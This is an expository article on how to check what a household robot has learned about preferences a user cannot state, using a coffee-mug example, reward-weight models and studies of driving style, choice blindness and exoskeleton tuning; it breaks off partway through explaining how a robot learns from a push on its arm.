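# Checking what a household robot has learned about preferences its user cannot put into words

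## What the robot has learned and what it would mean to be right

In robotics, preference learning means inferring from a person's actions how they want a task done. The person might push the robot's arm, demonstrate the task or choose between two behaviours. The robot turns this evidence into a numerical estimate of what the person likes and plans its movements accordingly. Checking that estimate is a separate problem, and it is hardest when the person cannot describe the preference, because there is then no description to compare the estimate with.

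Suppose a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table to its user without spilling any. On most trips, the user nudges the arm by hand about halfway across, and the robot adjusts its later trips a little. When asked why, the user can only say that the motion "felt wrong". After a week, the robot's settings have changed, but it is hard to tell whether they are now correct, and it isn't obvious what "correct" means here.

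### Household robots in late 2026

Robots do chores in ordinary homes, though in small numbers and often under teleoperation (remote control by a human). Sunday, an American startup, put its robot Memo into 20 unfamiliar homes this autumn. According to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, Memo carried out 121 laundry-folding jobs over several weeks, handled 1,860 garments and ran without teleoperation for 99.8% of the working time. In July, Sunday had reported a 99.1% success rate at folding laundry in places new to the robot. The company says a home robot needs to be able to respond to different users' preferences. The number of garments handled doesn't measure that ability, because it would include any shirt folded in a way the household dislikes.

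Paid robot cleaning depends much more on people. Tau Robotics began offering humanoid cleaners in San Francisco at the end of July, at $30 an hour for selected applicants. Its chief executive said in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid, so a person operates each robot from a central location with AI assistance. The company had done only a couple hundred cleanings by early November, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), a summary of a reporter's trial. A cofounder said the robots could already vacuum and mop without human help. A pilot still performed the motions for making beds and folding laundry, and the robot copied them. 1X's humanoid NEO, on sale for $20,000, also relies on an operator wearing a virtual-reality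 headset, according to the Russian magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

Tau trains its later models on data from the teleoperated cleanings. A robot that learned this way would probably start out carrying mugs the way its pilots did, and its user would then be correcting habits it had learned from strangers.

Household robots are still unreliable at basic chores. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, report that some users of robot housekeeping services saw water spill when the robot tried to grasp a mug. In October the roboticist Wai-keung Fung wrote, in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), that no robot system could yet reliably handle the whole laundry process, from carrying the basket to ironing. Research prototypes are improving quickly,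 though. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, connected a general-purpose AI model to a humanoid's library of motor skills, and the robot tidied an unfamiliar kitchen without any training specific to that room. As robots get better at finishing chores, more of the corrections users still have to make will be about how the chores are done.

### Four things "felt wrong" could mean

*TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task, which is what the robot should do, from a style, which is how it should do it. When the robot wipes the table, how hard it presses is a matter of style. That is hard to put into words, because a request such as "a bit more pressure than before" doesn't specify a force. The mug's route across the table is also a matter of style. A user who can't explain a nudge may be in any of four situations, which call for different checks.

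The user may have a preference they could state but haven't. They know they don't want hot coffee near the laptop, but said only that it "felt wrong" because they were busy reading email. In this case, it is easy to ask a better question, write down the reply and compare the robot's settings with it.

Or the user may act on a preference they cannot state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, writing in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others but usually cannot say how. A tacit preference is one that shows in what a person does or chooses but that they cannot state accurately. The mug user nudges the arm in much the same direction every time, and would do so tomorrow, but cannot say what the nudges have in common. In this case, only behaviour can serve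 as evidence of the preference.

A user may also state the preference wrongly. When asked why they push the mug down towards the table, they say "keep it away from the laptop", because that is a sensible thing to say about coffee. Yet they keep pushing it down when the laptop is in another room. Behaviour doesn't always seem to be the better guide in such conflicts, though. A user with a stiff shoulder may push the robot's arm down because they can't comfortably push it any other way, and then what they said is the better guide. Whoever checks the robot has to record the conflict as a finding and look for its cause.

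Finally, the user may have had no preference until somebody asked. Suppose the robot shows two ways of setting the mug down, one with the handle to the left and one with it to the right. The user has never thought about handles, but picks left. Psychologists have evidence that questions often help form the preferences they seem to measure. If the robot's question produced this preference, the user had no earlier one for the robot to get right or wrong.

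We can't tell these cases apart from one nudge. Repetition helps somewhat. A user who nudges the robot the same way on twenty trips, without remembering the earlier nudges, is probably responding to something stable, whereas an answer made up on the spot may well be different next month.

### How the robot represents a preference

The robot learns a short list of numbers. A trajectory is the full path of the robot's motion from start to goal, and a feature is a measurable aspect of that path. The mug example has three features, each ranging from 0 to 1.

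| Feature | A value of 0 | A value of 1 | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to table | mug travels 30 cm up on average | mug travels just above the surface | 0 |
| Distance from laptop | mug passes over the laptop | mug never comes within 50 cm of it | 0 |
| Uprightness | mug lies on its side | mug stays level throughout | 1 |

The last column holds the reward weights, which set how much each feature counts for or against a trajectory. The robot starts at (0, 0, 1), so at first only keeping the mug level matters. All the numbers in the mug example are illustrative; nobody measured them on a real user.

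To score a trajectory, written $\xi$, the robot multiplies each feature value $\phi_i(\xi)$ by its weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$R(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + w_3\phi_3(\xi)$$

Suppose path A carries the mug at an average height of 24 cm, passes 5 cm from the laptop and keeps the mug level. Its feature values are (0.2, 0.1, 1). Path B stays 6 cm above the table, keeps 35 cm away from the laptop and tilts the mug by 9 degrees on average, a tenth of the way to lying flat. Its values are (0.8, 0.7, 0.9). Under the starting weights, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.9, so the robot takes A and the user reaches out to push it off that path. Each push then changes the weights by a rule that compares the robot's own path with the one the user seems to be pushing it towards.

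A score alone doesn't predict what a person will choose, since people are not perfectly consistent. Most work in this field bridges the gap with a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person chooses A over B as a logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, of the difference in score:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

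The rationality parameter, $\beta$, measures how reliably a person's actions or choices follow their reward weights. At $\beta = 0$, the person chooses at random. When $\beta$ is very large, the person almost always picks the path with the higher score, even when the scores are close.

With $\beta = 5$ and the starting weights, the difference in score is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, and multiplying by 5 gives 0.5. Since $e^{-0.5}$ is about 0.607, the probability of choosing A is 1/1.607, or about 0.62. The robot's initial model therefore predicts that the user will probably choose A, the path they in fact keep pushing the robot away from.

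Now suppose that this user actually cares about height, and that their own weights are (0.6, 0, 1). Path A scores 0.12 + 1 = 1.12 and path B scores 0.48 + 0.9 = 1.38. Multiplying the difference of 0.26 by $\beta = 5$ gives 1.3, so the user picks B about 79% of the time. That would fall to 56% with $\beta = 1$ and rise to 99% with $\beta = 20$.

Because the model is a plain sum, it cannot represent a user who minds height only when the mug is near the laptop, unless an engineer adds a feature for that combination. It also leaves out anything the user cares about that no feature measures, such as how fast the arm moves. The weights also have no fixed scale. If every weight doubles and $\beta$ halves, all the predicted probabilities stay the same, so no number of choices could distinguish the two versions. Engineers usually avoid this problem by fixing $\beta$ or the overall size of the weights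 in advance.

Robledo and colleagues store what the robot learns as a low-dimensional code for each style, rather than as reward weights, and a language model adjusts the code on request. That robot has no access to the user's true style either, so somebody still has to decide whether the code it selected is the right one.

### Three standards of correctness

The most natural standard is that the robot's weights match the user's. It is also the most demanding, because weights that fit the user's real concerns should carry over to tables and objects the robot has never encountered. But nobody can observe a user's weights. In a laboratory, experimenters can get round this by telling participants what to want or by simulating a user whose weights they chose. In a real kitchen there are no known weights to compare against, and if the user has no view about mug handles, there may be no weights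 to match.

A more practical standard is that the robot's choices match the user's on new cases. A tester can show the user two paths that were not used in training, note which one they pick, and check whether the robot's model ranks that path higher. The robot should not be expected to score perfectly, because the user's own choices vary. The user with weights (0.6, 0, 1) picks path B over path A only 79% of the time, so a robot with exactly those weights would mispredict about one such choice in five.

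The remaining standard is that the user is content after living with the robot's behaviour. This is arguably the purpose of learning preferences, since people buy a robot to bring coffee the way they like it rather than to model them accurately. But contentment takes a long time to measure and is easy to misread.

In the mug example, the robot can easily meet one of these standards while failing another. Suppose the laptop is placed so that lower paths also stay farther from it, and closeness to the table and distance from the laptop always have equal values. The user's weights are (0.6, 0, 1), but the robot has attributed all the nudges to distance from the laptop instead of closeness to the table and learned (0, 0.6, 1). Both sets of weights give 1.30 on a path with values (0.5, 0.5, 1) and 1.38 on one with values (0.8, 0.8, 0.9). The robot's choices match the user's on every comparison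 possible at this table, even though its weights are wrong.

Then the user moves the laptop. A low path runs right beside it, with values (0.9, 0.1, 1), and the alternative is higher and farther away, at (0.1, 0.9, 1). The two paths score 1.54 and 1.06 under the user's weights, but the robot's weights reverse those scores. With $\beta = 5$, the user takes the low path about 92% of the time, while the robot's model predicts the high one with the same 92% confidence. So "matches on new cases" means little until somebody specifies the cases. If the laptop had never moved, the error would not have affected the user.

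Contentment can fail while the other standards hold. Suppose the robot has all three weights right and predicts the user's choices as well as possible. But its arm moves very slowly whenever it is near the table, and after a month the user finds this infuriating. None of the comparisons varied the arm's speed, and the user had little reason to mind the slowness in a ten-second clip.

Corrections can also stop when the robot is not right in the other senses. A user who stops nudging the arm may have got the path they wanted, but they may also have grown used to a path they once disliked, or decided that correcting the robot isn't worth the trouble. The record looks the same in each case, so the absence of corrections is weak evidence of success unless somebody also asks the user or offers an alternative path to compare.

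Checking a preference the user cannot state therefore depends mostly on choices in new cases. These choices can be observed without asking the user to explain anything, and well-chosen cases, such as one where a laptop has been moved, can expose wrong weights that everyday cases hide. But the test is only as reliable as the user's own choices. If the same person, shown the same two paths on a different day, often picks the other one, a mismatch with the robot may reflect the user's inconsistency as much as the robot's error.

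## How well people know and report what they want

A user's words, actions and choices can all be evidence of what they want. Researchers have studied all three, though mostly outside the home. Much of the evidence comes from studies of driving, where experimenters can record how a person drives and later have the same person judge that driving from the passenger seat.

### Driving and being driven

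One common way to teach a robot is by demonstration. The user does the task, and the robot looks for reward weights that would explain what they did. This method assumes that people do a task the way they would like it done for them. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption on 15 students in a driving simulator.

In the first session, each participant drove a 9.6-mile virtual route containing 14 driving tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slow car or turning left at a light. They returned later as passengers in a simulated autonomous car, which took them through six of those tasks, grouped into four tests. The car drove each test in four styles: aggressive, defensive, the participant's own and another participant's. The researchers didn't tell participants that one of the styles was theirs. They also changed the scenery,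 reordered the tasks and smoothed the recordings, because people in pilot runs had recognised their own driving from the jerks caused by the simulator's stiff brake. Participants rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

Basu and colleagues scored each driving style for defensiveness by averaging measured features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in a turn. Participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = .012). Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style from their own on at least one test.

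They mostly didn't realise this. On each test, between 80% and 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at .86 with that of the style they thought was theirs, but the style they thought was theirs correlated at only .40 with how they had actually driven. On each test, between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own style. One participant said during a replay of their own lane change that the car had left a lot of room, "more than I would have probably".

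The researchers concluded that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive, which may not be how they actually drive. If the same holds for carrying coffee, a user who shows the robot how to carry a mug across the kitchen may be demonstrating a style they would dislike in the robot. If they later watch the robot and say "yes, that's how I do it", that may only show that they like it.

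The study is small, though, and 12 of its 15 participants were between 18 and 24. The simulator did not move, so nobody felt the braking. The p-value comes from about 60 pairings of a person with a test, but four answers from one student are less informative than one answer from each of four students, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The preference for defensive driving was significant on only two of the four tests. On the first test, a lane change, several participants had driven more defensively than the defensive car, and the average choice was more aggressive than their own driving.

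Participants' failure to recognise their own driving style also needs careful interpretation. Random guessing among four styles would be wrong 75% of the time, so participants did better than chance at a task the researchers had deliberately made hard. The correlation of .86 between liking a style and thinking it similar to one's own may partly reflect the interview, in which people rated the two together. Passengers who enjoyed a ride may have assumed that they drive that well themselves.

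The participants may instead have had one preference as drivers and another as passengers, without being mistaken about either. A passenger can't brake, so it is reasonable for them to want a bigger gap than they would leave when driving. This would explain why the participants preferred a defensive car, but not why so many failed to recognise their own driving. We also don't know what style they would ideally have wanted, since they could only choose from four.

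A larger survey supports part of the result. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drive and how they would want a self-driving car to drive, then scored the answers from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive). The average was 0.48 for people's own driving and 0.38 for the car they wanted. The two scores did not differ significantly among respondents who said they trusted self-driving cars, but those who distrusted them wanted the car to drive clearly more gently than they did.

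The survey didn't measure anyone's driving, so it can't show whether people describe their driving correctly. It also gives some reason to doubt that people want the car to drive as they think they drive. If that were generally true, the two averages should have been about equal, because both came from self-description. Instead, people on average asked for a car that drives more gently than they said they drive themselves. Trust may explain some of the gap, in which case it might shrink as people get used to the cars.

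The best later study took place on a real road and had a different result. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, had 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drive on a motorway near Stuttgart. The employees drove normally for the first half of the route, then demonstrated how they would want an automated car to drive for the second half. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), normal driving averaged 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38 and the demonstrated preference averaged 0.36, a difference that was not significant (p = .272). The drivers also described their own style fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.49 between their self-ratings and their measured style.

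Participants then rode in a car that drove very defensively, averaging 0.18 on the same scale. The 23 people whose own style was close to the car's rated its comfort higher than the 19 who drove more aggressively than it did (2.26 against 1.83, where 3 was the best rating), which contradicts the claim that everyone wants a gentler car. But 26 of the 42 said the car's style was one they would want, or the only one they would want, even though it was much gentler than the average style they had demonstrated. Perhaps people can't easily show from the driver's seat how they would like to be driven as passengers, so when asked to, they mostly drive as usual. Basu and colleagues had raised this possibility five years earlier.

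The driving studies therefore reach different conclusions about how far people's wishes depart from their habits, but they agree that a demonstration isn't a safe standard for checking a robot. A demonstration alone doesn't show whether the person's habits match their wishes. A nudge on the robot's arm is a somewhat safer standard, because the user makes it while the robot is serving them.

### Asking people for their reasons

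Asking people to explain their preferences may not reveal the real reasons for them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements and instead report whatever cause seems plausible. In one study it describes, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

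Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), argued that the stocking test was unfair because shoppers probably inspected the pairs from left to right, looking for quality at each step. If shoppers switched whenever the next pair seemed at least as good, they would often choose the last one. Their report that they chose on quality would then be true, and position would matter only because it set the order of inspection. So the test shows that people can miss an influence on their choice, but not that their stated reasons are always invented.

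Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, noted that the 1977 article was hugely cited but no experimental programme had continued its work. To fill that gap, they offered a method called choice blindness, introduced the year before, which examines individual choices more directly. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

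Participants noticed the swap at the time on only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting every later sign of suspicion raised the figure to at most 26%. Raters who didn't know which trials were swapped found the explanations for swapped and unswapped faces equally detailed, emotional and confident. Some participants justified their supposed choice with features that only the rejected face had, so those features could not have explained the original decision. A Singapore replication, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a similar detection rate of 16.9%, and also that people's ratings shifted towards the face they had been led to believe they chose. The shift was present minutes later but was gone when the researchers retested after days or weeks.

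*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) raises the serious objection that many people may notice the swap and keep quiet. The researchers ran the experiment on a computer, with eight swaps in 30 trials, and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. With colour photographs, 41 participants reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which trials had been swapped, participants correctly picked out 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had widened on those trials too. Several said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

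The result was weaker with faces, which the original study had used. When tested with faces, 23 participants could later identify only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Participants reported swaps more often when they had been confident of their choice, and missed more swaps when the two faces were similarly attractive. People are therefore probably less blind to their own choices than the original 13% suggests, especially when they care about the difference.

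People's explanations are still an unreliable way to check a robot, even if some people notice a swapped photograph and don't say so. Of the ten people who reported no swaps in the photograph experiment, eight admitted giving reasons for a picture they knew they hadn't picked. Whether a person misses the swap or is too polite to mention it, the listener hears a fluent reason that has nothing to do with the choice. A user may accept a robot's wrong description of their preference in the same way.

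Asking people for their reasons can also change what they choose. In *Introspecting about Reasons can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students pick a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a painting by an artist such as Monet or a humorous poster. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Of these, 36% took a humorous poster, compared with 5% of the other students. When the researchers telephoned about three weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters than those who had not.

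The researchers thought this happened because some qualities are easier to put into words than others. People can more easily say why a joke is funny than why a painting is pleasing, so writing down reasons makes them more likely to choose the joke. In the kitchen, a user can easily say "it's too close to my laptop" but may not even think of "it's too high". A robot that asks for a reason before each comparison could therefore lead the user to choose based on distance from the laptop. Asking for the choice first would be safer. The risk is probably smaller for people who know the subject, since Wilson and two colleagues found in 1989 that explaining an attitude tended to change it in people who knew little about the subject, but not in people who knew a lot.

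What people say about their preferences can still be useful. In a later dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu asked people which of two simulated drives they preferred and why. Learning from both answers recovered their preferences more accurately than learning from the choices alone. A stated reason can help identify which features to consider, even when it doesn't reliably show how much each one matters.

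### How the question shapes the answer

People can choose between options without explaining their preferences, but this method has its own problems. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. Participants chose between the bets in each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

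A person with a settled preference between two bets should put the higher price on the one they choose. But of the 173 participants in the first experiment, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The usual explanation is that people pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose, and to the amount they could win when they set a price in dollars. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the effect disappear by paying real money and ruling out alternative explanations, but it persisted.

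Slovic and others took such reversals as evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever the question makes prominent. This is a stronger claim than saying that people have trouble reporting what they want. If it holds for the height of the mug, the user could give one answer when choosing between two paths and another when setting the height with a slider, and there would be no earlier preference to check them against. However, bets with nearly equal value are close to a worst case, and people rarely reverse a clear preference, such as for a dry table over a wet one.

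People's answers can depend on the display as well as the wording. Robots often collect preferences by showing video clips, which takes less effort than acting out each option. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) tested whether people give the same answers in different displays. They showed 31 people pairs of routes by which a small wheeled robot could drive past a standing person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs three times, once in a virtual-reality headset, once in video from above and once in video from the standing person's viewpoint.

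| Displays compared | Same answer |
|---|---|
| Virtual reality and view from above | 69.2% |
| Virtual reality and first-person video | 68.6% |
| View from above and first-person video | 67.0% |

Since tossing a coin would give 50%, these figures are low. It is tempting to blame the display, but the study never showed anyone the same pair twice in the same display, so it has no baseline for ordinary inconsistency. Suppose a person's preference is fixed and they pick their favoured route with probability $p$ each time. The chance that two independent answers match is

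$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

With $p = 0.81$ this comes to about 69%, even if the display has no effect. The mug user from the worked example, who picks path B over path A 79% of the time, would likewise make the same choice both times in only about two-thirds of repeated trials.

There are some signs that the display affected people's answers. Random disagreements shouldn't lean in any direction, but when people changed their answer between virtual reality and video, they tended to favour shorter and straighter routes on video, and sometimes let the robot pass closer to the person. De Heuvel and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance, because they had not controlled how the two routes in a pair differed. They also trained a separate robot controller on the answers from each display. The controller trained on virtual-reality answers kept an average of 1.33 metres from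 the person at the closest point, while the one trained on answers from the view from above kept 1.20 metres.

Participants also felt more confident of their judgements in virtual reality, probably because a small robot on a screen is less imposing than one that appears to be rolling towards you. A household robot that asks its questions through a phone app may have the same problem, because someone watching a clip of a mug passing over a laptop faces no risk of spilled coffee. The safest way to check is to show the user the robot itself moving in the room where it will work.

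### When preferences are stable

In a 1998 review of research on constructed preference, the consumer researchers James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne accepted that people can have well-defined preferences about things that are familiar and that they have experienced. Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for twenty years knows how strong they like it, but may have no settled view on how a robot arm should bring it if they first used one last week.

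Powered exoskeletons are useful for studying this because they are new to most people and their settings are hard to describe, but the wearer feels the result at once. In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) fitted motorised ankle braces to 24 people, half of whom had never used such a device and half of whom were knowledgeable about them. While walking on a treadmill, each person adjusted how strongly the brace pushed and when in the stride it did so. They made these adjustments by touching points on a blank grid, without being told what its two directions controlled (University of Michigan, *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings*, 2022).

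Even so, people repeatedly chose similar settings, taking an average of 105 seconds to settle on one. Preferred strength ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres between people, but one person's repeated choices had a standard deviation of only about 1.7. This consistency is probably the clearest evidence that a tacit preference can be real and measurable, since the participants could not have named the quantities they were choosing. Height and weight had no effect on the settings, so an engineer could not easily have guessed them.

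A more recent study suggests that people can manage more than two settings. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (2026), Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues gave 11 people a hip exoskeleton with four adjustable timings. Participants tried about 30 combinations and reached one they preferred in 11 minutes on average. Their final settings varied widely from person to person, and walking took about 17% less energy than when the motors gave no help.

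But the way of asking matters here too. In *Validation of a modified visual analogue scale to measure user-perceived comfort*, El Husaini, Maberry and Martin (2023) had 14 people walk in ankle exoskeletons under about ten settings, trying each setting twice for three minutes. After every walk, participants marked their comfort on a 100-millimetre line that also showed their previous mark. Repeat marks for the same setting could easily differ by up to 39 millimetres, although the typical participant used only about 40 millimetres of the line in total. The two rounds agreed on whether comfort rose, fell or stayed the same from one setting to the next in 48% of comparisons, while guessing would have given about a third.

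Several differences could explain why tuning gave repeatable answers and rating did not. Comfort is only one part of preference, and a person might prefer a less comfortable setting that feels steadier. People who tune a device can try the extremes first and then move back and forth around a setting they like, whereas the people rating comfort had to remember a walk that had ended minutes earlier. Some raters also said they felt a change at first but could no longer tell by the end of the three minutes. For the mug, this is a reason to show two paths back to back, or let the user adjust the height while the arm is moving, rather than ask for a score out of ten at the end of the day.

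Even repeatable preferences can change with experience. In Ingraham and colleagues' study, newcomers chose stronger assistance as the session went on, and knowledgeable users preferred more assistance than newcomers did. The newcomers' early settings accurately reflected what they wanted as cautious beginners, but a device that permanently kept the settings from the first ten minutes would have given them too little help later.

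There is less evidence about exposure to robots that share a person's space. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a navigation robot over three weeks. Over that time, they developed a stronger preference for having the robot, rather than themselves, ask bystanders to move or ask for help. The study apparently had only about six participants, so this is only a hint. In the German motorway study, trust in automated driving rose slightly after a single ride, from 3.47 to 3.64, whether or not the car drove like the participant. The participants were car company employees who had volunteered for the ride, and a more nervous group might have changed more.

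If household robots follow the same pattern, a user's corrections in the first week would partly reflect how they feel about having a new machine near them. A robot could pass a check that week even though the user will find its movements too cautious a month or two later.

### The assigned-objective problem

Most studies of robots that learn preferences can't show how well the robots handle preferences that users can't put into words, because the participants aren't expressing their own preferences. Experimenters usually assign participants a goal so they have a known answer to score the robot against.

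*PECAN* (2024), a typical case, tested ways for people to adjust a robot's style in tasks that included pouring coffee. The researchers told participants that style meant the distance the robot kept from their body, and picked four target styles at random for each person. The interface displayed the robot's maximum distance to help participants judge its performance. This is a sensible way to find out which controls people can use accurately, but the participants knew what they were aiming for and could read a number off the screen, which is nearly the opposite of having a preference they can't put into words.

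Other studies run most of their tests without people. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to speed up learning by starting from a rough guess at the reward and correcting it with comparisons. In the main experiments, a program answers the comparisons using a reward that the learner can't see. In a smaller test, five volunteers judged clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The screen showed each clip's total reward as a loose guide, so the volunteers could partly see the expected answer. The task also left little room for taste, since people agree on whether a window is open.

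If an experimenter tells a participant to keep the mug low, and the robot learns from their pushes to put a high weight on closeness to the table, that shows the learning rule works when someone knows their goal and pushes accordingly. It doesn't show whether the rule would work for a person with a tacit preference, who might push later, less consistently or only on bad days. These experiments can still rule out methods, because one that fails with an assigned objective is very unlikely to do better with a real preference.

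Some studies use participants' own preferences rather than assigned ones. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), participants ranked sets of robot-arm movements by how they wanted the arm to hand them an object. The researchers then compared participants' perceptions of the different learning methods, such as whether the robot seemed to have adapted to them. This approach is more realistic, but a person can feel that a robot has adapted to them when it has learned the wrong thing.

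### Choosing a standard for the check

Repeated choices among options the user has experienced are the best evidence a user can provide for checking what the robot has learned. The exoskeleton results show that such choices can be consistent even when the person has no words for what they are choosing. The betting and display results suggest keeping the form of the question the same throughout, showing the real robot where possible, and repeating some comparisons to see whether the answers hold. It also makes sense to wait until the robot is no longer a novelty, or at least to ask again then.

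A user's explanations are better used for deciding what to test. If the user says they nudged the robot because of the laptop, the tester can remove the laptop and see whether the user still chooses a low path over a high one. The tester should give more weight to what the user says when they state a rule they would hold to on reflection, such as never passing hot coffee over the baby. A person can sincerely want that rule kept even if they sometimes break it themselves.

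Demonstrations are a reasonable basis for the robot's first attempts because they show at least one way of doing the task that the user finds natural. They shouldn't be decisive when they conflict with choices the user later makes as a recipient. The user also makes corrections as a recipient, but these only concern paths the robot happened to take, and a push can be awkward or badly aimed.

Sometimes even a user's careful choices give the tester no standard for checking the robot. If the user compares the high and low paths ten times over a month and picks each about half the time, the user has no stable preference between them, and the robot may as well take whichever path is less likely to cause a spill.

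## Learning a preference from a push on the robot's arm

A physical correction is a push, pull or twist that a person uses to change the robot's motion while it works. It is useful evidence of a tacit preference because the user doesn't have to put the preference into words. But the robot's sensors register only forces, and turning forces into reward weights takes several steps, each of which involves a guess about what the user meant. Anyone checking the result needs to know these steps, because an error in the correction, the sensors or the update rule can produce a wrong weight.

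### From disturbance to evidence

Engineers have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. The most common scheme, impedance control, makes the arm behave as if springs and dampers held it to its planned path. The arm gives way when the user pushes and returns to the path when they let go. This is safe, but the mug user would have to push again on every trip. Song, Liang and Zheng (2025) note in *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* that robots guided by hand still typically resume their original path afterwards.

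In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues argued that people often push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. The robot chooses its path by maximising a score, so if the path is wrong, the weights behind the score are probably wrong. The paper therefore treats the correct weights as known to the user but hidden from the robot, and each push as evidence about them. A user with a tacit preference couldn't state any weights, but the method only needs the user to push as if they had some.

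Ideally, the robot would keep a posterior, a probability distribution over the weights the user might have, and revise it after every push. That takes too long to compute on an arm that has to react while someone is holding it, so Losey and colleagues keep only the most probable set of weights. In a simple simulated task, this robot did only slightly worse than one that kept a distribution. Its regret, meaning the score it lost by not knowing the weights from the start, was 0.62 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.55. But a checker has no record of how sure the robot should be, because the mug robot stores only three numbers whether it has received one ambiguous push or fifty consistent ones.

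### From a force to an intended trajectory

The robot must detect a push before it can learn from it. In Song and colleagues' method, sensors measure the torque (turning force) at each joint, and the robot subtracts the torque that its own motion should produce and attributes the rest to contact. Because noise makes this remainder fluctuate, the robot smooths it and registers a contact only when it stays above a threshold for several readings in a row. The robot might therefore learn nothing from a gentle nudge. If a mug is fuller than the robot's physical model allows for, the robot could also mistake the extra weight for a hand pressing down.

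Next, the robot works out the intended trajectory, which is the path it infers the person wanted when they pushed. The user touched the arm at only one point on its journey, so the robot has to fill in the rest. Losey and colleagues do this by bending the planned path:

$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$$

Here $\xi_r$ is the robot's planned path and $\xi_h$ is the intended one. $U_h$ lists the force at every moment of the trip, and is zero except at the moment of the push. The number $\mu$ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix $A$ ties each point on the path to its neighbours, so the path bends like an elastic band pinned at both ends. Without those ties, the push would move only one point.

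Suppose five evenly spaced points describe the mug's path, and the user pushes the middle one down 10 cm. With the version of $A$ that Losey and colleagues used, the points on either side move down 5 cm and the ends stay put. The robot treats this bent path as what the user wanted, including the part the mug has already travelled. A user who only wanted the mug lower at the halfway point cannot convey that with one push. The size of the bend also depends on force, so the robot learns more per push from users who push harder.

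### From an intended trajectory to new weights

The robot now has two paths, its own and the intended one, and needs to find weights that would explain why the user pushed from one towards the other. Losey and colleagues assume that the user prefers paths that score well but doesn't want to push the arm far, because pushing takes effort. This gives a probability for each intended path, given the user's weights $w$:

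$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r, w) \propto e^{R(\xi_h) - \lambda \lVert \xi_h - \xi_r \rVert^2}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the user minds the effort. This is close to the Bradley–Terry rule for choosing between two paths, with the rationality parameter fixed at 1, except that the user is choosing among all possible paths. To get an actual probability, the robot would have to add up this quantity over every path the arm could take. Losey and colleagues approximate that sum using the robot's own path, which gives

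$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r, w) \approx e^{R(\xi_h) - R(\xi_r) - \lambda \lVert \xi_h - \xi_r \rVert^2}$$

The push is therefore most probable under weights that score the intended path well above the robot's own. This assumes that every push improves the path. If a user bumps the arm while reaching for a biscuit, the robot will still treat the resulting path as intended and look for weights that score it highly.

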